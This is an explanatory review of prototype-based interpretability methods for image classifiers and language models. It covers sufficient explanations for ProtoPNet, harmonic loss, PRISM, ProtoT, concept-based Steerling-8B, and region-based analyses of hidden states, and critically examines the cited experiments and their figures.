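The second prototype is evidence for the *emperor* penguin, yet adding it guarantees the class "royal penguin", because the user then knows that no remaining prototype scores above 3. A sufficient explanation therefore differs from a list of reasons for the prediction. Users also need to know that the prototypes are listed in descending order of score, since the guarantee depends on the limit this order places on the scores of the omitted prototypes.

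### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and her co-authors trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image sets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes the algorithm had to list.

| Image set | All predictions | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
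| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show ten prototypes. Ten are about enough to guarantee the prediction on MNIST, but a guarantee takes 239 on average for bird images and about 90% of the network's prototypes for CIFAR-100. Soria and her co-authors conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading.

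The averages don't support "nearly all" for every image set. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. The wrong predictions, one in ten, raise the overall average to 24.9.

Incorrect predictions needed longer explanations on every image set where the comparison was possible. Soria and her co-authors suggest using explanation length as a warning sign. The gap between the two highest class scores is easier to compute and might work just as well, because a narrow gap leaves less room for unlisted prototypes to vary and so tends to require a longer explanation.

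### Why the numbers may be too high

The algorithm protects against every combination of similarities within the allowed ranges, including combinations that no real image might produce. The second penguin image, for example, would have to show a royal beak, an emperor beak and an emperor neck patch together, and Soria and her co-authors give only its scores, not a photograph. Also, if a network has two nearly identical head prototypes, their similarities will always be close, but the algorithm allows one to be 0 while the other is at its maximum.

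A second method from the same paper uses the distances between prototypes to rule out some impossible combinations of similarities. If a latent vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, then the vector must be between 4 and 6 from the second. Knowing the vector's similarity to one prototype therefore narrows its possible similarities to the others.

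On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 8.7 similarities for a guarantee, compared with 41.4 for the simpler algorithm. On CIFAR-100, it needed 323 instead of 897. The comparison is fair for these datasets because their encoders produce a single latent vector per image. The simpler algorithm therefore needed most of its 41 prototypes on CIFAR-10 only to exclude geometrically impossible combinations.

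The method is less helpful when the encoder produces a grid of vectors, because it must list pairs of positions and prototypes. For the bird images, explaining a correct prediction required an average of 671 pairs, and explaining an incorrect one required all 98,000. Even the geometric method allows latent vectors that the encoder might never produce from a real photograph. Nobody has measured how short the explanations would be if they had to cover only real images.

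A guarantee is also stricter than many users need. For the images in Davoodi and colleagues' study, the ten best matches alone produced the model's prediction, but a sufficient explanation must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other prototypes take. A user who only wants to know why an image got its class may need only a list of the largest contributions to the gap between the top two classes. A guarantee matters more when someone plans to apply the explanation to new images, as in "birds with this head are clay-coloured sparrows".

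### Other prototype networks

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that don't use ordinary distances, including TesNet, which they adapted to use cosine similarity, and a version of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are Gaussian units with separate widths. For PIP-Net, they added an algorithm that first lists every prototype with a weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly. It then assumes that all unlisted prototypes have the maximum similarity of 1, and lists more of them until no other class can outscore the predicted one.

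The table gives the average number of prototypes listed. Except in the second row, the algorithm lists the highest similarities first.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| PIP-Net, predicted class first | about 216 | 103 | 30 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |

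Soria and her co-authors conclude that heads with few weights and no negative ones are best suited to guarantees. This is because an unlisted prototype with no weight for a rival can't help that rival win. PIP-Net has the shortest explanations for birds and flowers if the better of its two algorithms is used each time. On pets, however, TesNet's explanations contained 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it has ten per breed, while PIP-Net's contained 30.

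PIP-Net's average on birds is 18, but the standard deviation is 38, so some images must need far longer lists. Even so, 18 is much closer than ProtoPNet's 314 to a number a person could check.

These figures depend on the particular trained network as well as its design. ProtoPNet needed 239 prototypes for birds in the 2025 experiments and 314 in 2026, with an accuracy of about 84% both times. Soria and her co-authors also left out pruning, a common step that removes or merges prototypes after training. Pruning would shorten all the lists.

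The geometric methods remain slow on large problems. On birds, one of them averaged about 40 minutes per image for ProtoPNet, and none finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian network. The algorithm that lists similarities from highest to lowest took about two seconds or less, but it doesn't use the distances between prototypes.

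## Language models built from prototypes

Researchers first used prototypes for text in classifiers, which sort whole passages into a few categories. ProSeNet (2019) compares an encoded sentence with stored training sentences. ProtoTEx (2022) shows the training texts nearest to the prototypes that most influenced a decision, and in a user study these examples helped non-experts recognise propaganda in news articles. Proto-lm (2023) adds a prototype layer to a pretrained language model. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) tested prototype classifiers on text that an attacker had altered, for example by misspelling words, and found that they were generally more robust than the same language models without prototypes. A classifier can be useful and robust even if its prototypes don't mean what readers think.

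A model that writes text has a harder task because at every position it must choose the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A transformer serves as the encoder and turns the text so far into a *hidden state*, a list of roughly a thousand numbers. An output layer serves as the classification head and turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

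*Loss* and *perplexity* measure how well the model predicts the next token, and lower is better for both. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

### One centre for every token

The simplest way to put centres into a language model is to give each token its own centre. An ordinary output layer scores a token by the dot product of its weights with the hidden state. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead treat the token's weights as its centre and make its probability proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance from the centre to the hidden state. They call the resulting training objective *harmonic loss*. A larger n makes the probability fall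 more sharply with distance, and they recommend setting n to the square root of the number of dimensions in the hidden state, which is about 28 for 768 dimensions.

With n = 28, small differences in distance can have a large effect on probability. If one token's centre is at distance 1 and another's is at 1.1, the first token is 14 times as probable. With the same gap at distances 10 and 10.1, it is only 1.3 times as probable. The model therefore becomes less certain far from all the centres, as a radial basis function network does. Since each token has only one centre, the token with the nearest centre is always the most probable.

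Baek and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits without an encoder. The ten centres look like blurred digits, while an ordinary layer's weights look like noise. Accuracy was 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% without it. This is unsurprising because with one centre per class, as in learning vector quantization, choosing the nearest centre is equivalent to comparing linear scores.

The same equivalence weakens one of their arguments. In a toy problem with five classes, four points surround a fifth, and only the harmonic layer learns to pick out the one in the middle. But they define the ordinary layer without biases, and it could solve the problem too if it had one for each class.

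They then trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text, one with harmonic loss and one with the ordinary loss. The harmonic version reached a loss of 3.146 (perplexity 23.2) and the ordinary one 3.159 (perplexity 23.5). The harmonic version also had a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

To measure interpretability, Baek and colleagues compared pairs of words with the same relation, such as "jump"/"jumped" and "fasten"/"fastened". If the model represents the past tense consistently, the step from the first word to the second should be the same in both pairs, and the four vectors should form a parallelogram. The harmonic model came closer to forming parallelograms for all twelve relations they tried. They measured this only in the two dimensions along which the word vectors vary most.

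This shows that the word vectors are more orderly, but not that a person can explain a prediction with them. A centre in the digit model is a picture, while a centre in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers with a token attached. "The model wrote 'jumped' because the hidden state was nearest to the centre for 'jumped'" is a faithful explanation, but it leaves out what a reader would want to know, which is why the hidden state was there.

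*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tested other distances and more models. The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, depend heavily on the encoder. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and, for cosine, shows the better of two versions.

| Encoder | Ordinary layer | Harmonic, Euclidean | Harmonic, cosine |
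|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 26.2 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Small convolutional network | 38.0 | 24.1 | 26.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.6 |

They report that cosine distance gave the best overall results for BERT and GPT designs, but that no version gave a satisfactory trade-off for a Qwen design. In a GPT model with 2 billion parameters, the ordinary and harmonic versions learned at almost the same rate.

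Miller-Golub and colleagues count a model as more interpretable if a few directions account for most of the variation in its hidden states. A model can score well on this measure by discarding information. In the simple network above, using one of their distances instead of the ordinary layer raised the share of variation in two directions from 29% to 98%, but lowered accuracy from 26.2% to 22.6%. A reader still has to find out what the two directions mean.

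### PRISM: a prediction as a sum of prototypes

A centre for each token cannot show what kind of context led to the prediction. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called PRISM in which all tokens share one bank of prototypes, each meant to represent a recurring pattern in the training text. Three of the four authors are affiliated with Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

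Copying ProtoPNet's classification head would require a weight for every pair of prototype and token. With 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens, that is 100 million extra weights, as Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, point out. PRISM avoids this by placing the prototypes in the same space as the hidden state and reusing the ordinary output layer:

1. The transformer produces a hidden state z.
2. The model computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, and replaces negative values with zero.
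3. It keeps only the highest similarities, for example 16 out of 1,024.
4. It multiplies each of those 16 prototypes by its similarity and adds them up. The difference between z and this sum is the *residual*, r.
5. The output layer W converts every part into token scores.

The scores are therefore

Wz = Wr + a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + …

where p₁ is the first active prototype and a₁ is its similarity. Wp₁ is a fixed list of scores, one for each token, so a person can read off which tokens a prototype favours.

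One of Ley and colleagues' examples comes from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A character learns that broken things can be fixed "with a little", and the model must predict the next word. One active prototype mainly supports "bit", another supports "help", "work" and "fix", and a third supports "love", "care" and "kindness". The display shows four prototypes and combines the other 12 with the residual in one column, so it has the same sufficiency problem as a list of ProtoPNet's top ten.

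PRISM discards negative similarities because Ley and Adebayo wanted explanations to rest only on positive evidence. But the scores in Wp₁ can be negative, so a prototype that resembles the context can still lower a particular token's score.

Training combines four losses. One is the usual prediction loss, and another penalizes a large residual. The remaining two are *clustering losses*. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. Li and colleagues used a similar pair for their digit prototypes.

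Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype should be the centre of a cluster instead of a copy of one example, because a position in a text has only one actual next token but many possible ones. They therefore do not project prototypes onto training examples. They illustrate each prototype with the training passages that activate it most strongly.

### What the clustering losses change

Ley and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on TinyStories, varying the strength of clustering. *Coverage* is the average similarity between a prototype and the nearest hidden state in a large sample of text, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The last two columns show how much the loss rises when the researchers remove the prototypes or the residual from the sum.

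| Clustering | Loss | Coverage | Rise without prototypes | Rise without residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 7.92 | 0.61 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 8.09 | 0.61 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 8.08 | 0.64 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 7.97 | 0.73 |

Standard clustering brings the prototypes close to real hidden states and barely worsens the model's predictions. It also makes the prototypes more specific. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the top prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

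The removal figures show that the sum of the active vectors makes up most of the hidden state, and any set of vectors that rebuilt it equally well would pass the same test. The figures are nearly the same with and without clustering, so they do not show that the model depends on anything resembling a typical example.

Removing the residual raises the loss by 0.64 and perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6, so the model would be almost twice as uncertain if it used only its prototypes. Activating more prototypes shrinks this gap. With 64 active, removing the residual raises the loss by only 0.20, but the explanation is four times as long and its prototypes are less specific to the predicted word.

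PRISM has so far worked much less well for interpreting a finished model than for building a new one. Ley and colleagues froze the transformer of an ordinary TinyStories model and trained a PRISM output layer on top. Prediction was as good as before, but coverage reached only 0.359 with both clustering losses and a small trainable adapter. Using just the loss that pulls prototypes towards hidden states raised coverage to 0.473, less than half the 0.987 of a model trained with prototypes from the start.

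### An exact sum over an opaque encoder

Ley and Adebayo call the contributions "causally faithful". The prototype terms and the residual always add up exactly to the model's real scores, but this would be true of any prototypes, including random ones. If the score for "cake" is 6, good prototypes might contribute 5.5 and the residual 0.5, while random prototypes might contribute 0.2 and the residual 5.8.

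PRISM computes the residual by subtraction and then adds it back, so the output layer receives the original hidden state unchanged. If someone deleted a prototype from the bank and ran the trained model again, the residual would make up the difference and every token score would stay the same. Ley and colleagues see an effect when they remove a prototype because they hold the residual fixed. The prototypes shape the model during training, but in the finished model they divide up a score that the transformer has already determined.

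The transformer itself is as hard to interpret as any other. The largest PRISM model has 48 layers, and its prototypes appear only after the last one. An explanation can show that the hidden state resembled a "cake" prototype, but not which earlier words produced that resemblance or how. Ley and colleagues suggest that future work place prototypes in earlier layers.

High coverage means that each prototype lies close to at least one real hidden state, but the prototype may also respond to many unrelated contexts. Ley and colleagues found that 73% of randomly chosen pairs of positions in the standard TinyStories model share an active prototype. Each position has 16 active prototypes out of 1,024, so if all were active equally often, at most 25% of pairs could share one. Some prototypes must therefore be active far more often than others, and a single short label is less likely to fit those.

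The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the labels after being given each prototype's favoured tokens and the passages that activate it most. Ley and colleagues describe the labels as lightweight summaries, and one of their examples shows why caution is needed. A prototype has the label "psychological concepts" because it favours words such as "purpose", "belonging" and "identity". But both passages the paper prints for it end in "a sense of", so the prototype may just represent what tends to follow that phrase.

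Ley and Adebayo sorted the 16,384 prototypes of an earlier PRISM model by topic and found that about 35% concern word forms, 20% concern grammar, and 7% concern medicine and biology. These proportions probably reflect what predicting the next token involves, but they mean that a typical explanation will be about spelling and sentence structure rather than ideas.

### Tracing a prediction to training data

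PRISM is mainly meant to show which training examples a prediction depends on. To do this, Ley and Adebayo list the training passages nearest to each active prototype. They report that searching beyond about 1% of the training data finds no closer matches. The method therefore takes little compute, but the result also suggests that many other passages would match about as well. The model might have learned the same prototype without the passages listed.

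Ley and colleagues use a more careful method to estimate how a small change in a training example's weight would move the prototypes and thereby change the prediction. Storing a short record for each example made the method about 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, a standard technique that considers all the model's parameters. The stored version kept roughly 80% of the examples that the full version ranked in the top 5%.

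That comparison tests a shortcut against the full method it approximates. The rankings also overlap with those of EK-FAC, but Ley and colleagues do not treat EK-FAC as ground truth. The direct test would be to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether the prediction changes. They leave this for later work and note that retraining could also change the transformer, a change their method does not account for.

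### Larger models

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary GPT models of four sizes on 10 billion tokens each. The table gives perplexity and the average score on seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. The first four rows use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the last uses Nemotron, a broader collection that includes code.

| Parameters | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, PRISM | Test average, GPT | Test average, PRISM |
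|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

On FineWeb-Edu, the gap almost closed at the largest size. But that model had twice as many prototypes as the smaller ones and activated 32 at a time instead of 256, so size may not be the reason. On Nemotron, the largest PRISM model was still clearly behind, and it needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model at 10 billion. The prototype layer adds only 1.7% to the parameters of the largest model and slows training by less than 3%.

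### Turning prototypes up and down

If prototypes correspond to recognisable patterns, changing their contributions should change the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Ley and colleagues tested this first on multiple-choice questions. They kept the model fixed and trained a small *controller* that uses the active prototypes to calculate a correction, which it adds to the model's score for each answer. Average accuracy across four sets of questions rose from 40.6% to 43.3%. The same procedure raised accuracy by only 0.3 points when they instead used a sparse autoencoder, which splits up a model's hidden states after the model has been trained.

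More than half of PRISM's gain came from one of the four sets, and neither method helped consistently on questions with two options. The autoencoder was also trained on only 10 million tokens, while PRISM's prototypes were trained along with the model on 10 billion. Still, some of the corrections make sense. When asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the model first answered "white light". After the controller weakened a prototype for colour and brightness and strengthened others for electricity and heat, the answer changed to "heat".

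In the second test, Ley and colleagues tried to stop the model from writing sexual content. They compared each prototype's favoured tokens with a list of keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts from prompts designed to elicit such content, suppressing the flagged prototypes for one text in each pair. Another language model scored the sexual content of each text from 0 (little or none) to 2 (substantial).

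Suppression lowered the average score from 0.668 to 0.154, while the score for writing quality stayed at about 1 out of 2. Of the 555 texts that originally scored 2, 475 dropped to 0 and none stayed at 2. However, about 12% of the texts that originally scored 0 scored higher with suppression.

The intervention was also much stronger than switching the prototypes off. Subtracting an active prototype's contribution once would cancel it, but Ley and colleagues subtracted it five times. They did the same for flagged prototypes outside the 32 active ones, which had contributed nothing to the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can push the model away from a topic, but not that these prototypes caused the original text.

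Some of the flagged prototypes were false positives. One favours "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender", so suppressing it could also affect ordinary writing about gender. The experiment compared suppression only with doing nothing, so it can't show whether directly lowering the scores of the listed keywords would have worked as well.

### ProtoT: prototypes in every layer

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, put prototypes inside the part of the network that PRISM leaves untouched. In an ordinary transformer, information moves between positions through *attention*, which lets each position draw on every earlier one directly. Their model, ProtoT, removes attention and sends the information through 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has its own prototype, a learned vector that controls what goes in and what comes out:

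1. The *write gate* compares a token's vector with the 32 prototypes by dot product. A softmax turns the results into shares, and each channel receives the token's information in proportion to its share.
2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of everything written to it so far. With every step, older information loses weight by a learned factor β.
3. The *read gate* compares the current token with the same prototypes, after a further learned transformation, and combines the channels' averages according to the new shares.

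Suppose a channel has β = 0.5 and received a share of 0.9 from "queen", two steps back, and 0.2 from "old", one step back. Their weights are 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so "queen" makes up 69% of the channel's content and "old" 31%. With β close to 1, a channel can retain information over a long passage.

Unlike ProtoPNet's training, ProtoT's does not pull prototypes towards real examples, and its use of the dot product means that a token can match a prototype strongly without being close to it. Yordanov and colleagues still expect the prototypes to become meaningful, because each channel stores only an average. A channel that received several unrelated kinds of information would blur them together, so training should favour channels that specialise.

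To test this, they collected the ten passages that most activated each prototype and asked GPT-5.1, a language model, to identify each set's main theme, rate how clearly it stood apart from other themes, and count the unrelated themes. They did the same for a LLaMA-style transformer of the same size, using both its attention heads and features from a sparse autoencoder, and for a baseline meant to have no meaningful structure.

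| Units | Clarity of main theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, better of two selections | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Baseline | 3.2 | 7.0 |

ProtoT scores best, but its prototypes still average almost four unrelated themes in their ten strongest passages, far from one concept per prototype. A prototype should look most coherent in those passages, so its weaker activations may be more mixed. Yordanov and colleagues warn readers to treat the labels as approximations and not trust them too much.

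Their editing experiments provide better evidence, because they change the model instead of describing it. They disrupted a prototype that responds to female words, measured the probability of "women" in sentences where it was a likely next word, and did the same for other concepts. The table gives the changes in probability and the largest change in perplexity, all in per cent.

| Target word | Largest fall | Average fall | Largest change in perplexity |
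|---|---|---|---|
| women | 16.6 | 3.1 | +0.3 |
| girls | 10.7 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| New Zealand | 21.5 | 10.0 | +3.5 |
| COVID | 22.0 | 4.5 | +5.6 |
| mental | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Disrupting a prototype for male words raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%, and disrupting an unrelated one had almost no effect. The prototypes therefore influence the words their labels suggest, and disrupting them does little damage to the rest of the model. But the average effects are small, even though when Yordanov and colleagues tested several prototypes on a sentence, they used the largest fall. Most of the information the model uses to predict "women" must be elsewhere, in other channels or in the layers between them.

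Another experiment suggests that the gates account for only part of a prediction. Yordanov and colleagues made small changes to sentences without altering their meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. They then forced the gates to use the same shares as for the original sentence. If the gates had caused the shift, the predictions should have moved back. This reduced the average shift by about a fifth for altered punctuation and about a tenth for typing errors, but made almost no difference for synonyms, abbreviations, contractions and spelling variants.

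The design makes ProtoT worse at predicting text. In the largest comparison, ProtoT had a test perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the LLaMA-style model and 26.5 for Mamba, another design without attention. ProtoT did better when a language model judged its writing, scoring above the LLaMA-style model and slightly below Mamba. All these models were small and learned from only about 250 million tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how ProtoT would compare at the sizes people use.

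ProtoT is particularly weak on long texts. When Yordanov and colleagues increased the context length of small models from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the LLaMA-style model's perplexity improved from 62.7 to 61.9, but ProtoT's worsened from 80.7 to 83.0. ProtoT must fit everything it retains from the text into 32 averages per layer. This bottleneck is meant to make the channels readable, but it also limits the model. Making each channel wider helped more than adding channels, which suggests that the averages were losing information.

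### Starting from named concepts

Guide Labs chose named concepts before training its largest model, Steerling-8B, so that no one would have to guess what a learned prototype means. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compiled about 33,000 concepts, used an automatic annotator to mark which ones appear in each passage of the training text, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to detect them. An earlier paper on the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), explains that the output layer receives only a weighted sum of concept vectors, so the original hidden state can't bypass them as it does in PRISM. But the sum also includes unnamed concepts, which usually outnumber the named ones. They are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, so they play much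 the same role as PRISM's residual. Madsen and colleagues report average test scores within about 10% of those of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and they found that larger models route more of each prediction through the concepts. The names are only as reliable as the annotator, and because it labels whole passages, the model has to learn which words in a passage express the concept.

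## Regions and directions in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models such as Llama and Gemma store no prototypes, so researchers look for concepts in the hidden states that each layer produces. Most of this research assumes that concepts are directions. If each concept instead occupied its own region, researchers could describe the model with centres and distances, as they do a prototype network.

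### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that many concepts, such as sentiment, grammatical number and harmfulness, correspond approximately to directions in the hidden state. The dot product of a hidden state with a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding more of the direction to the hidden state should make the model behave as if the concept were stronger. A hidden state is a sum of many directions, so it can carry several concepts at once.

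Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so it can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. A model can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the hidden state's dot product is 1 with that concept's direction and −0.5 with the other two, and a unit can ignore negative values. When two concepts are present at that strength, the dot product with each of their directions is only 0.5 because they partly cancel. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret because, as *SLAM* (2026) explains, each one combines many concepts.

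A *sparse autoencoder* is a two-layer network meant to split a hidden state x into *features* that each represent one concept. Its first layer turns x into a much longer list z of feature values, most of which are zero. The second layer multiplies each nonzero value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild x. Training minimizes |x − Dz|² + λR(z), where D holds the directions, R penalizes nonzero values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers.

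### What each kind of unit misses

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first rises with the temperature that a text describes, and the second is 5 for French and 0 for English. A direction-based unit outputs the first number minus 2, or zero if the result is negative. A distance-based unit outputs a Gaussian of width 1 centred on (3, 0), the hidden state for an English text that describes something lukewarm.

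| Text | Hidden state | Direction-based unit | Distance-based unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, English | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Lukewarm, English | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hot, English | (6, 0) | 4 | 0.01 |
| Lukewarm, French | (3, 5) | 1 | 0.00 |

The direction-based unit tracks warmth in both languages, but it cannot single out "lukewarm" because hot texts always score higher. The distance-based unit singles out the lukewarm English text but misses the lukewarm French one, because distance depends on every number. A real hidden state carries many concepts at once, so local units would need a separate centre for each common combination.

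### Each autoencoder assumes a shape

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an autoencoder can isolate a concept only if the concept's shape matches the region where a feature is active. In the common ReLU design, which sets negative values to zero, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU adds a threshold, but its regions are limited to the same shape. TopK keeps only the k features with the highest values. It can therefore separate concepts by angle, but it must use the same number of features for simple and complicated concepts.

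Their own design, SpaDE, stores a prototype for each feature and computes

z = sparsemax(−λd²)

where d² is the list of squared distances from the hidden state to the prototypes and λ is now a scaling factor. Sparsemax works like a softmax but sets the lowest shares to exactly zero. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 4, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Hindupur and colleagues compared the four designs on increasingly realistic data. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else.

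- On artificial clusters in two dimensions, some clusters lay behind others, as "lukewarm" lies behind "hot" in the example above. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. SpaDE's best feature scored 1 on both.
- On artificial clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded its number of dimensions. The other designs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster.
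- In a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower.
- On photographs of ten kinds of object, encoded by the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most specific features and scored 1 on a few classes, such as French horns.

These tests show that the choice of autoencoder affects which concepts researchers find. None of them used a pretrained language model, so they do not show that concepts in a large language model form separate clusters. Hindupur and colleagues also studied only concepts that exclude each other, so they did not test overlapping ones, as in a text that is both lukewarm and French. They acknowledge that SpaDE can split one concept into overly specialised features.

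The results also don't show that SpaDE's advantage comes from measuring distance. Sparsemax depends only on differences between scores, so a linear layer with suitable biases could replace the distances and give exactly the same shares, as with learning vector quantization. The advantage may therefore come mainly from making features compete. SpaDE's features are also not strictly local, since the shares sum to 1 even when a hidden state is far from every prototype.

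### Dividing a language model's hidden states into regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied a regional method to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which describes the hidden states as a collection of Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre μ and, in their main models, ten directions along which its members vary most. The method assigns a hidden state to the cloud that best explains it and writes the state as

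x ≈ μ + Wz

where W holds the cloud's directions and z says how far to move along each one. The description therefore combines a region with directions that apply only inside it.

Models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds were fitted to 100 million hidden states. One cloud in Llama covers genres of fiction. Moving a hidden state towards the cloud's centre makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the cloud's internal directions makes narrower groups of words more likely, such as "detective", "espionage" and "spy". Other clouds are narrower, and one covers only the word "National". A broad concept usually spans several neighbouring clouds. Of 670 clouds that a language model judged, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three.

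The centres alone approximate the hidden states poorly. Replacing each state with its nearest centre from a standard clustering gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of MFA. In the figures from Shafran and colleagues, MFA with 32,000 clouds had a lower error than the autoencoders in one of the two layers tested in each model, although they write that autoencoders rebuilt the states more accurately in every setting.

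On average, an estimated 96% of an MFA description was interpretable, weighted by the size of its parts, compared with 29% for autoencoders. The comparison favours MFA because an MFA description has only two parts to interpret, the region and the position within it. Students judged the position by comparing a text with its neighbours, while a language model judged whether each autoencoder feature's existing label fitted the text.

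### Locating and changing a concept

Two sets of experiments tested whether these descriptions identify something the model uses. In the *localisation* tests, a method had to find the part of a hidden state that carries one piece of information, such as the continent of a named place. Researchers then changed that part and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. In a separate task, the method had to find the information that points to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS (last column) uses labelled examples to find the best directions, while autoencoders and MFA learn their parts without labels.

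| Model and information | Autoencoder | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

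MFA beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from the training data, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs to the benchmark's own examples, while the autoencoders were trained on general text. DAS beat MFA on six of the eight tasks. Even principal component analysis, an old method that finds the directions of greatest variation, beat MFA on answer position in Llama, scoring 74.3%.

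Two further tests separate the contribution of regions from that of directions. For the facts about places, using only the centres in Gemma was as accurate as using the full method, and so was using a single cloud, which has directions but no division into regions, so these tasks give no reason to prefer either view. For answer position in Gemma, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with centres alone and to 35% with a single cloud, so that task needed both a region and the directions within it.

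The *steering* tests measured whether an intervention could make a model write about a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues either added an autoencoder feature's direction to the hidden state or moved the state part of the way to an MFA centre. A language model rated the texts for relevance and fluency on scales from 0 to 2, and the final score combined the two ratings. MFA's median score was roughly double that of autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in one layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples.

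Regions do better than directions when the method learns without labels, but directions usually do better when researchers can use labelled examples to choose them.

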